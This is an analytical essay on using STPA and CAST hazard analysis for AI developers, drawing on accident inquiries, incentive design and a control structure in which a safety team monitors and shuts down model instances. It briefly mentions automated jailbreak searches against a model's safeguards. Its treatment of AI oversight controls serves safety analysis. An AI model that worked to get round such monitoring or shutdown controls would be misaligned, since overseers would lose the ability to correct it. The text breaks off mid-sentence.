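# Incentives, competition and culture as control actions in STPA of AI organizations

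## What STPA counts as control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out in advance how a system could cause a loss. An analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, each of which issues instructions to something below it and receives reports back. The analyst then examines how those instructions could lead to harm. A controller can be a computer, a person or an organization. Engineers have used STPA on aircraft, spacecraft, nuclear plants and cars, and in the last few years a handful of researchers have applied it to companies that develop AI.

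Those companies are harder to analyze than a cockpit. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, has a board, managers and regulators that issue something like instructions. It also has investors who expect growth, rivals who may launch first, and staff who learn from one another what it is wise to say in a meeting. All of them affect what the company does, but few do so by giving orders. How many of these influences an STPA can include depends on what the method counts as control, and its founding texts define control more broadly in some places than in others.

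### The accident model behind the method

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. Older models explain an accident as a chain of events in which a failed part or a human error sets off the next event. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson argued that such chains leave out too much. Some accidents involve no failed part. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander because its software mistook sensor noise for the touchdown signal, although both the software and the sensor met their specifications. Other causes are too remote from the accident to count as events. Leveson cites studies that found management's commitment to safety, together with the safety culture of the organization or industry, to be the most important factor in accidents, and neither happens at a particular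 moment.

STAMP explains accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of events. A system stays safe as long as something enforces limits on how its parts behave together, and a loss means the limits were missing or not enforced. Leveson takes her conditions for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, contain a model of it, and be able to find out its state. A thermostat meets all four conditions with a target temperature, a switch, a crude rule about what heating does, and a thermometer. A company's board meets them with a strategy, the power to appoint executives, an understanding of the business, and reports. Analysts use this model in STPA to anticipate accidents and in CAST to investigate them afterward.

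The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard guide to the method, uses the term "control" broadly. It includes design features such as backup parts and barriers, processes such as maintenance, and social controls such as government regulation, culture, insurance, the courts and individual self-interest. It also says that the design of an organization's incentives can partly control how people behave. On this reading, nearly everything that puts pressure on an AI developer is a form of control, but the method's step-by-step procedure is stricter about what counts.

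### The four steps, on an aircraft brake

Leveson and Thomas explain the procedure using an airliner's wheel brakes. In the first step, the analyst identifies the losses that stakeholders refuse to accept, such as deaths or a wrecked aircraft, and then the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. An aircraft that slows too little after landing is in a hazardous state, but a wet runway does not count as a hazard because the aircraft's designers have no control over the rain. The first step therefore also sets the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts over which the designers have some control and treating everything else as environment.

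The second step is to draw the control structure, in which height on the page represents authority. On the airliner, the flight crew sits above a computer called the brake system control unit, which sits above the wheel brakes. Downward arrows represent control actions, such as the crew arming the automatic brake or the computer applying it. Upward arrows represent feedback, such as wheel speed. Each controller has a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls, and a control algorithm, which is how it decides what to do given that picture. In a human controller, these are beliefs and decision-making habits.

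In the third step, the analyst looks for circumstances in which each control action in the drawing would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways, all of which are possible for the automatic brake.

| How the control action is unsafe | Automatic brake |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No braking after landing, although the crew has armed the system |
| The controller gives it | Braking during a normal takeoff |
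| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Braking ends before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed |

Each entry has to name the context that makes the control action dangerous. Braking is needed on landing, for example, but could wreck an aircraft during takeoff once stopping has become riskier than continuing. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete. Finer variants, such as braking too weakly or on one side only, fall under the second. This completeness covers the ways a given control action can be unsafe, but doesn't ensure that the analyst has included every control action in the diagram.

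The fourth step describes the reasons in loss scenarios. If the automatic brake stays off after touchdown, its control unit may have failed. The unit may also be working correctly, but with a process model that shows the aircraft as still in the air because the wheels are skimming over a wet runway and turning too slowly to register a landing. In other scenarios, the command is correct but has no effect, for instance because hydraulic pressure is low.

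*STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) teaches a more structured way to do this last step. It sorts scenarios by where the problem starts: the controller makes a bad decision despite good information, the information is bad, the command does not reach the controlled process as given, or the process behaves wrongly regardless of the command. When the information was good, the analyst has to explain the decision by examining the controller's responsibilities, decision rules, beliefs, and any other inputs it had at the time.

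### A control structure for a frontier developer

Institutions can be drawn in the same kind of diagram. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives a general one for a regulated industry, running from Congress through regulators, courts and insurers to company management and finally the machinery. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) draws the lower end for AI. In its generic developer, a safety and security oversight function and a software engineer are above an AI coding agent, which changes the company's code. Joining the two diagrams, with a board and executives in between, gives a small structure for a frontier developer:

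| Controller | Acts on | Control actions (down) | Feedback (up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Regulator | Legislation | Government reports, hearings, lobbying |
| Regulator | Board | Regulations, standards, penalties | Incident reports, whistleblowers |
| Board | Executives | Appointments, budgets, strategy | Status reports, risk assessments |
| Executives | Safety team | Safety policy, resources, priorities | Test results, warnings |
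| Safety team | Model | Restricting access, shutting down an instance | Monitoring logs, evaluation results |

People can take any position in a control loop. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) names the parts of the loop as the controller, the controlled process, the sensing and the actuation. An employee who reports a concern to the regulator, for example, acts as a sensor.

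Step three then applies to each row in much the same way as to the brake. For the bottom row, Carlucci and colleagues give the example of an oversight team that shuts down an instance of the model too late, after it has produced harmful output. In one of their scenarios, the team sees the problem in time, but the company's decision procedure delays the shutdown. Controls in higher rows can also come too late. Leveson notes that standards can take years to develop, so they may lag behind the technology they are meant to govern.

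The table's entries for resources and lobbying both come from Leveson's own diagram. Management provides resources to the people below it, so money already has a place among the control actions. Lobbying goes up to the legislature and appears alongside hearings and accident reports as feedback. Lobbyists plainly want to change what legislators do, but the diagram classes their work as feedback because of how STPA distinguishes control from influence.

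### Who controls whom

Leveson and Thomas give a test for deciding which arrows are control actions. Control involves purposeful decisions towards a goal. It typically also involves supervision. The controller watches the lower party, is better placed to judge how that party is doing, and steps in when the higher goal is at risk. Control also goes with authority, but it doesn't require the lower party always to obey. For example, a pilot may disregard an instruction from air traffic control in order to save the aircraft, and air traffic control is still the controller.

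The test does not require a command. Leveson and Thomas say that managers exercise control when they assign priorities, as do airlines when they issue standard operating procedures. Leveson, following the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, also allows for control in which a higher level sets loose objectives and the lower level decides how to meet them. A chief executive who announces that speed comes first this quarter has therefore performed a control action, even if nobody has told the safety team to skip a test.

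The test excludes components that merely influence others. A high temperature reading can cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the thermometer does not control the controller. A pilot who declares an emergency gets an immediate response from air traffic control but has no authority over it. Leveson and Thomas conclude that being able to influence another component's behaviour does not by itself imply control. Similarly, a rival's product launch may change a developer's plans more than any memo from the board, but the rival neither supervises the developer nor has authority over it.

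This is in tension with the broad list earlier in the same book, which includes culture as a social control. A culture makes no decisions and pursues no goal, and self-interest supervises nobody. One way to reconcile the two passages is to require a controller for every control, so that incentives count when somebody designs them and culture counts when somebody sets out to shape it. This reading fits the wording about the *design* of incentives and the four conditions Leveson took from Ashby. But it leaves out incentives that nobody designed and habits that nobody set out to teach, and there may be many of these in a young and fiercely competitive industry.

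### Four places to record an influence

An analyst can still include an influence that fails the test, such as pressure on a developer to release a model by a certain date, in one of four other places in an STPA. The amount of scrutiny it gets varies a good deal between them.

If the chief executive sets the date, the analyst can record it as a control action, with an arrow from the executives to the safety team. Step three then applies in full. The executives might set a date too early for the tests the model needs, keep to it after the safety team has found a problem, or postpone it only after the team has cut its testing short. The analyst then writes separate scenarios for each of these in step four, so a control action is analyzed more thoroughly than any other entry.

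The pressure may instead reach the executives as news, such as a report that a competitor plans to launch in the spring. The analyst can then draw an arrow into the executives and label it feedback or other information. Leveson and Thomas allow the second label for communication outside any control relationship, for example between controllers of equal rank. The analyst doesn't examine such an arrow in step three, but asks in step four whether the information was wrong, late or misread.

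A third possibility is to leave the pressure out of the control diagram and record it as a cause in a loss scenario. For example, the executives approve a release before the tests are finished because they believe a competitor is weeks away. Leveson and Thomas do something similar in their chapter on organizations, which lists pressure from management to downgrade the risks of important projects as a possible reason for poor risk management. A cause recorded this way explains one unsafe control action. If the same pressure also affects hiring, the testing budget and what the company tells its regulator, the analyst has to think of it again each time.

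Last, the analyst can leave the pressure outside the system and record an assumption about the environment, for example that no competitor will release a comparable model before testing ends. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose designers assumed that there would never be more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles during the following twenty years. Somebody has to keep checking this assumption because many calculations in the system depend on it. They also list beliefs about what customers want, because the whole marketplace can change. Recording an assumption this way brings monitoring with it, but the assumption only shows when to reopen the analysis and does not explain how competition would affect the people making the decision.

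The method leaves the choice among these to the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues write that deciding what counts as a controller is a matter of interpretation, and that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different structures.

### A wrong label and a missing arrow

Leveson and Thomas argue that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. If an analyst draws a control action as feedback, they will miss it in step three, which covers only control actions. But they will find the same scenarios in step four, which covers the effects of missing or delayed feedback.

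For example, a safety team's objection to a release can be treated as a control action or as feedback. One analyst treats it as a control action, a hold on the release, and writes in step three that the team might fail to impose the hold when tests have found a dangerous capability. Another treats it as feedback to the executives, so the unsafe control action is the executives' approval of the release of a model with a dangerous capability. In step four, this analyst explains the approval by saying that the safety team's warning came late or never came. The two analyses describe the same accident and would probably recommend the same repair.

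The argument is good for the mistake it describes, but it relies heavily on step four. Thomas reports that in eight years of trials, the newer form of that step found previously overlooked scenarios and causes in every case. He developed the newer form himself, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the improvement. But if he is right, the step that was supposed to catch the mislabelled arrows in 2018 was missing some scenarios and causes.

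A larger gap, which better scenario-writing only partly closes, appears when the diagram has no arrow for the launches of rival companies. Both analysts in the example had drawn one. Without it, step three does not examine the launches, because it covers only the control actions in the diagram. Step four starts from the unsafe control actions already listed and works through the inputs that each controller receives, and the rival's launch is not among them. Step four can therefore catch a scenario that step three missed only if the arrow is in the diagram, under one label or the other.

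Some prompts in step four can lead the analyst to causes that are not in the diagram. Both versions of the step list missing feedback as a possible cause, meaning information that a controller needed and did not get, as when the brake unit receives no sign of touchdown. Competitive pressure, by contrast, is an input that the executives do receive and that may make their decision worse. Thomas's question about why the controller would make this decision is closer to this case. One of his template answers is that the controller also received another input, which made the action appear reasonable. He leaves that input unspecified, so it could be a rival's launch. He adds that the answers may have to come from experts on the system and not from the analyst. The analysis can therefore still include a pressure missing from the diagram, provided that someone taking part thinks of it and is willing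 to bring it up.

For any influence on an AI organization, then, three questions need separate answers: whether the notation can represent it in one of the four places, whether the procedure prompts the analyst to look for it or leaves that to luck and experience, and whether published analyses include it. A yes to one question tells us little about the next. For example, the notation can represent investors and rival companies, at least as sources of information, but Carlucci and colleagues set their system boundary at the edge of the company and include neither among their three controllers.

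## Pressure and culture in accident investigations

Official inquiries suggest that pressure from investors and rivals often contributes to accidents, so an analyst who leaves them out of a control structure may miss some of the causes. In very different industries, investigators have traced physical failures back to budgets, deadlines, competitors and the way a company treated people who brought bad news.

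### Four inquiries

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organizational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Foam had come loose on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had begun to treat foam loss as a repair job between flights. The board connected this habit to years of tight budgets and to pressure on managers to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 2004.

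Two years after *Columbia*, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Operators had overfilled a tower while restarting part of the plant. The US Chemical Safety Board also examined decisions made higher in the company and found that BP had set targets to cut budgets by 25 percent in 1999 and by another 25 percent in 2005, although much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair.

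Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing, under heavy financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, had responded by cutting costs and holding to its schedule. Regulation gave Boeing a further reason to change as little as possible. According to the Ford School's *Boeing 737 Max*, the Federal Aviation Administration applied more relaxed checks to technology it had already approved, so a MAX that resembled older 737s would get through certification quickly. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

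The most recent of these inquiries concerns the *Titan*, a submersible that imploded in June 2023 on a dive to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people aboard. Investigators produced a report of more than 300 pages with 17 safety recommendations, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). The primary factor they identified was the failure of OceanGate, the operator, to follow established engineering protocols for safety, testing and maintenance, as The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable* explains. They also blamed lax oversight and a "toxic workplace culture" that put the company's finances above safety, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Bahgat (2025), in *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable*, adds that they noted intimidation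 tactics. For example, OceanGate fired David Lochridge, its most experienced submersible expert, and threatened him with retaliation when he wrote a report warning of severe design problems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Coast Guard Titan submersible investigation finds 'glaring disparities' in safety protocols*.

An STPA would put these findings in different places. BP's executives set the budget targets and the refinery's managers had to meet them, so the cuts pass Leveson and Thomas's test for a control action. Airbus had no authority over Boeing, so the pressure of its competition does not. Firing Lochridge was a control action, but if his colleagues drew a lesson from it about raising concerns, nobody had ordered them to.

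### Twelve accidents and ten themes

Four famous cases could be exceptions. A larger set comes from Taylor, May and colleagues (2018), in *Minimising the Risks of Major Industrial Accidents*, a project of the universities of Bristol and Bath. They studied the published investigation reports on twelve major events. *Columbia* and Texas City are among them, along with a gas plant explosion in Australia, a nuclear accident at Tokai-mura in Japan and the collapse of a passenger walkway at the English port of Ramsgate. The engineering failures had little in common, but the organizational findings recurred, and the team sorted them into ten themes:

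- leadership
- operational attitudes and behaviour
- safety management systems
- the business environment, often meaning commercial and budgetary demands
- oversight and scrutiny
- competence and training
- risk assessment and management
- organizational learning
- communication
- the management of contractors

Weak safety leadership preceded nearly all twelve events. In many of them, commercial pressure led people to take shortcuts, for example to finish a project on a very tight schedule or to carry out a major reorganization. Budget pressure also often reduced training, which made other weaknesses worse, and some client companies wrote contracts that did little to encourage contractors to report problems as they arose.

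The study is good evidence that investigators keep finding the same causes, but weaker evidence of how dangerous each cause is, because every organization in it had an accident. It leaves out the many companies with tight budgets and hard deadlines that go decades without one, so it can't show how much a tight deadline adds to the risk.

An analyst looking ahead may find the diagnostic questions that May and Weyman describe in *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies* more useful. The team turned its findings into statements of good practice, and then into questions a company can ask itself before anything goes wrong.

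The twelve reports may also be better than average. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) notes that regulators internationally still see a need for more rigorous analyses that uncover underlying causes. An ordinary incident report may not mention commercial pressure because the investigators stopped before they reached it.

### How CAST handles organizational causes

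CAST, the after-the-fact counterpart of STPA, uses the same kind of control structure. Analysts have applied CAST well beyond engineering. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis among the events studied with CAST.

Leveson set out the current procedure in her 2019 *CAST Handbook*, and Joel Parker Henderson summarizes it in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*. The investigator first assembles the facts about the system's boundary, the hazards, the events and the physical damage. The investigator then draws the control structure that existed to prevent this kind of loss, and explains why each component did not prevent it.

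Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list the safety responsibilities, unsafe control actions, context and process model flaws to record for each component, with the context explaining why the unsafe actions occurred. For BP's executives, the responsibility might be to fund the refinery's upkeep, and the unsafe control action might be an order to cut the refinery's budget while its equipment was in disrepair. The context would include the company's cost targets. The process model flaw could be the executives' reliance on a low rate of personal injuries, which was a poor indicator of the danger of an explosion.

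After the components comes a step for the control structure as a whole. The investigator looks for systemic factors, meaning flaws that cut across many components at once. Henderson's summary gives seven headings:

- communication and coordination
- the safety information system, which stores and shares what the organization knows about hazards
- the design of the safety management system
- culture
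- changes and dynamics in the system and its environment
- economics
- the system's environment

Recommendations come last.

An investigator who records pressure only as a cause of individual decisions might go through the board, the executives and the safety team without mentioning competition. With this step, the investigator still has to write something under "economics" or deliberately leave it blank. The heading also lets the investigator use one pressure to explain several bad decisions.

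The explicit headings seem to be fairly new. *Unravelling causal factors of maritime incidents and accidents* (Puisa, Lin and colleagues, 2018) lists the steps of CAST as they stood before the handbook, based on Leveson's 2011 book. The list has two questions about the whole structure, one on coordination and communication and one on changes that weakened control over time. Culture and economics might come up under either question, but the list doesn't mention them.

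Some recent analyses do contain such factors. In *CAST of an Adverse Event Involving Laboratory Data*, Harrington, Thomas and colleagues (2024) examined a laboratory testing failure at a clinic. The systemic factors they identified include poor communication between departments, economic pressures and insufficient regulation. In *Destructive Behaviors in Naval Shipyards*, Brower (2025) applied CAST to the overhaul of an American aircraft carrier, where sailors face a heightened risk of suicide and substance abuse. He found shortcomings in resources, planning and oversight.

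The CAST analysis of both 737 MAX crashes in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (Rose, 2024) is a counterexample. Its four conclusions all concern the methods that engineers use to assess an aircraft's safety. Those methods take too little account of human behaviour, offer no systematic way to find unrecognized assumptions, give limited guidance on accidents in which nothing fails, and handle circular causes badly.

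He gives a good example of an unrecognized assumption. Boeing stated in its assessment that pilots would recognize a continuous nose-down movement of the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, and follow the procedure for it. Nobody wrote down the further assumption that a malfunctioning MCAS would always move the stabilizer continuously. In fact, MCAS moved it by a limited amount, and after a reset it gave no command for five seconds.

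None of Rose's four conclusions concerns the race with Airbus, which was prominent in the House committee's account. Rose was studying assessment standards, so the omission probably reflects his question rather than a limit of CAST. Leveson warned in 2004 that an accident model can filter the causes an investigator considers. The purpose of an investigation is another such filter, even when the analysis includes a heading for economics.

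### STPA has no matching step

None of STPA's four steps includes examining the control structure as a whole for factors such as culture or economics. The nearest equivalent is in Leveson's 2011 book, where analysts looking for the causes of unsafe control actions also consider how controls may degrade over time. Otherwise, STPA has no separate category for a pressure that affects many control actions at once.

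An STPA can produce much the same kind of systemic finding as a CAST. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) carried out an STPA of the software that supports clinical decisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They reported seven systemic factors, including limited resources and competing priorities, delayed feedback, and inadequate oversight.

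An STPA analysis can end without identifying commercial pressure as a factor. In *System Safety of Over-the-Counter and Point-of-Care Testing*, Leveson, Thomas and colleagues (2024) used STPA on medical tests that people buy in shops or take at the point of care. The four main systemic factors they identified were missing oversight, vague oversight frameworks, poor communication and coordination, and gaps in data standards. Commercial pressure is not among them, although companies make and sell these tests for profit. It may have mattered less in this case, or the analysts may not have looked for it, which STPA's four steps would not have required them to do.

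A simple fix would be to go through CAST's headings at the end of every STPA. An analyst studying a frontier developer would then have to write something under "economics" even if the control structure contained no investor or rival.

### What 73 published analyses contain

Researchers use CAST and several other methods to look beyond the operator who made the last mistake. *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) reviewed journal articles from 1990 to July 2018 that applied one of four such methods to real accidents or incidents. The review started with 690 articles and kept 73. Of these, 43 used HFACS, 20 used AcciMap, six used STAMP or CAST, and four used FRAM, which maps how everyday variations in work can combine.

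Jens Rasmussen and Inge Svedung developed AcciMap. The analyst places decisions and events on six levels, from government policy and budgeting at the top to equipment at the bottom, and draws arrows from causes to effects. AcciMap has no fixed list of causes, so an analyst can write "pressure from a competitor" on the map without asking whether the competitor controls anybody.

HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, is much stricter. Its users sort causes into a fixed list of 17 to 19 categories on four levels, from unsafe acts up to organizational influences. The list builds on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses in several layers of defence line up. The standard version has categories for organizational climate and resource management, but no level for influences outside the organization, such as a regulator or a market.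 Eight of the 43 HFACS studies added a fifth level for these.

Across the methods, Hulme and colleagues found that analysts recorded more causes close to the accident than far from it. In the AcciMap studies that used comparable levels, analysts recorded an average of 13.4 factors at the level of physical processes and people's actions and 3.2 at the level of government policy and budgeting. In the HFACS studies, weighted by the number of accidents, they recorded skill-based errors in about 54 percent of accidents and organizational climate in about 9 percent. Most flaws in the CAST studies were similarly at the levels of operations, operational management and the company.

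The reviewers think the lower count of remote causes probably reflects the information available to analysts, and they caution against concluding that remote causes matter less. Counting also gives every factor equal weight. A decision to cut a budget is a single entry at the top of an AcciMap, but it may have contributed to a dozen entries at the bottom.

The review is weaker evidence about today's CAST than about the earlier version. Its search ended in July 2018, before the CAST handbook appeared, so none of the six CAST studies could have followed the handbook's list of systemic factors.

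### The same accident under different methods

Researchers have used both AcciMap and CAST to analyze the 2014 capsizing of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, which killed 304 people. By Hulme and colleagues' count, two AcciMaps contain 28 and 29 factors, while the CAST analysis contains 52 flaws. The units differ, so these totals don't show that CAST found nearly twice as much. The CAST total includes 25 unenforced safety constraints, 11 inadequate control actions, 2 feedback problems, 9 items of context and 5 mistaken mental models.

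The conclusions, which Puisa and colleagues describe as analogous, were much closer than the counts. One of the AcciMap teams thought it unfair to blame only the captain and crew, since safety problems at the company, the regulators and the government had all contributed. The CAST team described how commercial pressures and lax regulatory control had disabled important safeguards. Both methods could therefore identify causes of this accident at the level of the operator, the company and the state.

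Researchers have also compared STAMP with AcciMap on two smaller accidents. In the Mangatepopo gorge in New Zealand, seven members of a student group drowned during an outdoor activity. At Grayrigg in northern England, a train derailment killed one person and injured 30. The AcciMaps from these studies show how much the result depends on the case.

| AcciMap level | Factors, Mangatepopo | Factors, Grayrigg |
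|---|---|---|
| Government policy and budgeting | 1 | 0 |
| Regulators and associations | 3 | 1 |
| Local government and company management | 13 | 15 |
| Technical and operational management | 12 | 7 |
| Physical processes and people's actions | 18 | 31 |
| Equipment and surroundings | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 61 | 56 |

AcciMap has a government level in both columns, and the researchers left it empty for Grayrigg. They took their facts from the official rail investigation, so the empty level could mean that government policy played no part or that the investigators did not pursue it. Standard HFACS has no government level, so an analysis using it would not have shown whether any government factors were found.

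A hospital case shows a similar gap in STAMP. British researchers analyzed one medication error with both STAMP and root cause analysis, the usual hospital method. Hulme and colleagues count 14 flaws in the STAMP analysis: six in control, four in feedback and four in mental models. They count none under context, where an analyst would normally put understaffing or pressure to save time.

The choice of method sets some limits on which causes an analysis can include. AcciMap and CAST can include commercial or political causes, but standard HFACS can include them only if they lie inside the organization. Within those limits, the content of the official report seems to matter more than the method. Analyses of the *Sewol* accident reached similar conclusions with different methods, whereas AcciMap analyses of the gorge and railway accidents gave very different accounts.

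### Working backwards from a known loss

Nearly all of this evidence is limited because the researchers worked from the report of an earlier investigation into the accident. If commercial pressure was already in that report, a CAST that includes it shows that the method can represent commercial pressure, but not that an analyst using STPA a year before the accident would have thought of it.

The largest CAST study only partly escapes this objection. Puisa and colleagues applied CAST to 188 reports on incidents and accidents involving passenger ships and identified 1,250 faulty interactions between parts of the safety system. Many of these were absent from the official conclusions, so the method did more than reproduce those conclusions. However, the researchers say they found the direct and contributing causes in the analysis but inferred the systemic causes, which are the most remote.

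The 2015 fire aboard the cruise ship *Le Boreal* illustrates this kind of inference. An engineer trying to replace a clogged fuel filter opened the wrong one, which was under pressure, and a fire broke out near a very hot surface that poor insulation had left exposed. The official investigators suggested that a faulty visual memory had misled him. Puisa and colleagues also inferred that the manufacturer had not properly told the shipping company about a limitation in the design. They reasoned that the company would otherwise have addressed it in its safety procedures, because it had no particular reason to operate a ship with such a serious hazard.

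A shipping company might well have such a reason, since repairs cost money and can keep a ship in port. Cost may have had nothing to do with this fire, but the argument rules it out before anyone has investigated. The argument follows from an openly stated principle that people and organizations act according to their best knowledge and ability, so they should not be expected to act unsafely if they have accurate information, the right training and suitable tools. The principle is a sound defence against blaming an engineer on a night shift, but applying it to executives tends to make a commercial choice look like a problem of missing information. CAST's newer heading for economics would at least make an investigator consider cost as an explanation.

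Hindsight bias makes looking back from an accident even less reliable. Once people know how something ended, they tend to believe they could have predicted it. Henderson's summary recommends watching for phrases such as "should have" and "if only", and asking why each action seemed reasonable at the time. Pressure is especially easy to misjudge this way because almost every company has a cost target and a launch date, and both look like warning signs after a disaster.

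The best protection against hindsight bias is evidence from before the loss. BP's budget targets, Boeing's promise to Southwest and Lochridge's report on the *Titan* all existed before anyone died, and none of them depends on what a witness remembers thinking. But investigators found them by searching back from an accident, and nobody searches as hard through the files of companies that haven't had one.

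A fairer test would have analysts carry out an STPA using only documents written before an accident, without knowing what happened. Other researchers could then compare the results with the inquiry's findings on budgets, schedules and culture. Blind designs are possible in this field. Jamal, Arif and colleagues (2023) used one to compare STPA with HAZOP, an older hazard analysis method, in *Comparative Analysis of Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP) and Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*. Famous accidents would be hard to use, because most safety engineers know why the *Columbia* broke up.

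According to Henderson's summary, an STPA should in principle already contain the scenario behind any later accident. If the scenario is missing, the analysts overlooked it or the system has changed since. If it is there, the organization identified the danger but did not control it effectively. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends keeping the control structure and the list of unsafe control actions so that a CAST can start quickly after a serious AI incident. Investigators could also use these records to check whether the original analysts had written down the commercial pressure.

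### Culture as an explanation

"Culture" poses a further difficulty because it is much less definite than a budget cut. Reason (1997) remarked that many descriptions of organizational culture seem to engineers to have "the definitional precision of a cloud". His own working definition begins with shared values (what people think is important) and shared beliefs (how things work). Henderson's summary defines safety culture more narrowly, as the values and assumptions people use when making decisions about safety. It also lists some bad varieties, including cultures of denial, risk acceptance and "swagger".

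Cultural explanations of accidents can easily become circular. An investigator sees that managers ignored warnings, concludes that the company had a culture of denial, and then cites the culture to explain why the managers ignored warnings. The explanation adds nothing unless there is evidence of the culture apart from the decisions it is meant to explain. Such evidence might be a staff survey from before the accident, or the same behaviour in a part of the company not involved in the loss.

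On its own, the finding of a "toxic workplace culture" at OceanGate would be hard to use in an STPA. Lochridge's dismissal is much easier to use, because it has a date, a decision-maker and a person affected. An analyst can ask who had the power to fire a safety expert, whether anyone outside the chief executive's control would have received his report, and what his colleagues did with their own doubts after he was fired. An analyst can ask the same questions about an AI company's safety staff before there has been an accident.

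## Funding, rewards and official requests as control actions

Money and official letters are easier to analyze than a workplace culture because, like Lochridge's dismissal, they come from a known source on a known date. A finance chief approves a budget, a chief executive announces a bonus, or a government department writes to a company. The sender usually has a goal and some authority over the recipient, so an analyst can model the influence as a control action and apply the full STPA procedure to it. Predicting how the recipient will respond is harder.

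### Budgets and computing time

A budget limits what its recipient can do. A safety team with enough computing time for ten tests can't run thirty. Analysts can therefore treat the size of a budget much as they treat the force of a brake. For any control action with an adjustable quantity, Leveson and Thomas advise checking whether the action could be too small, too large or in the wrong direction for the situation.

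OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published one such amount when it previewed its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026. According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to run automated attacks on its own safeguards, searching for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past them in many different situations. A GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI models, and 1,000 of them would need about 29 days to do that much work.

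An analyst could ask whether these hours were enough for such a capable model and whether they went to the right tests, since a search for jailbreaks reveals little about what a model might do when nobody is attacking it. The executives could not answer either question from the total number of hours. They would also need to know which tests the model required and how many of them the team had to leave out.

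### A bonus for meeting a release date

A bonus changes which options are attractive to the recipient without removing any of them. Leveson and Thomas warn that giving managers bonuses for meeting timelines can lower quality. One weakness in their worked example of an engineering company is that project managers earn more for keeping to schedule and budget than for quality and safety.

Suppose the executives of a frontier developer promise a product team a bonus if it releases its next model by June 1. The team prepares the model for release and runs most of its safety tests. The hazard is that the public has access to a model with a dangerous flaw or capability that the company has not dealt with. The bonus can contribute to this hazard in all four ways that STPA distinguishes.

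| Type | Unsafe control action, with its context | Feedback the executives would need |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The executives offer no bonus for the date when the release would repair a dangerous flaw in a model already in use, and the team can earn bonuses for other work | A list of known flaws and how long each has gone without repair |
| Given | The executives offer the bonus when the tests need more time than the date allows, and the team decides how thoroughly to test | An estimate of testing time from somebody who will not receive the bonus |
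| Too early, too late or out of order | The executives set the date before anyone has measured what the model can do | Early capability results, and a list of the tests they make necessary |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | The executives keep the bonus in force after a test has found a dangerous capability that needs more study | Immediate notice of the finding, and a count of tests that the team has shortened or dropped |

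The first row is about releases that make a product safer. A team with no reward for the repair may leave it until last, so the lack of a deadline bonus can be unsafe, even though the bonus itself is normally the concern. Size matters too, because an extra week's pay and an extra year's pay are the same control action in the diagram, but the year's pay is much more likely to change what people do.

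Leveson and Thomas turn each unsafe control action into a rule by inverting it. Inverting the last row gives the rule that executives must suspend the bonus once a test finds a dangerous capability. This rule is hard to follow because the team would have to report the finding that cancels its own bonus. Unlike a wheel-speed sensor in a braking system, people offered a bonus have a reason to describe a worrying result as minor. Offering the bonus therefore weakens the feedback that the executives need to use this control action safely.

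One fix is to get the feedback from someone else. Leveson and Thomas suggest that an engineering company require an independent authority, rather than the project manager, to decide whether a project has passed each milestone, and a higher authority to settle disputes between the two. Neither arrangement helps much if the independent authority shares in the bonus.

### When every instruction is safe

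The executives might also tell the team to run every test on the list, report anything worrying, and delay the release if necessary. These instructions are safe, but the team could follow all of them and still test less carefully than before, because the list records only whether the team ran each test.

The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom developed the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). The model describes a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In a simple version, the worker's burden depends only on total effort, so moving an hour from one task to another doesn't change the burden. The worker also does a certain amount of work willingly, without a bonus.

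Take an engineer who is happy to work 40 hours a week on any mixture of release work and safety testing. Working a different total is a burden, which in dollars is five times the square of the difference from 40. The bonus shrinks with each day of delay, so every hour of release work is worth $50 to the engineer. The company can't measure careful testing well enough to pay for it. If *r* is the hours of release work and *s* the hours of safety testing, the engineer gains most by choosing the hours that maximize

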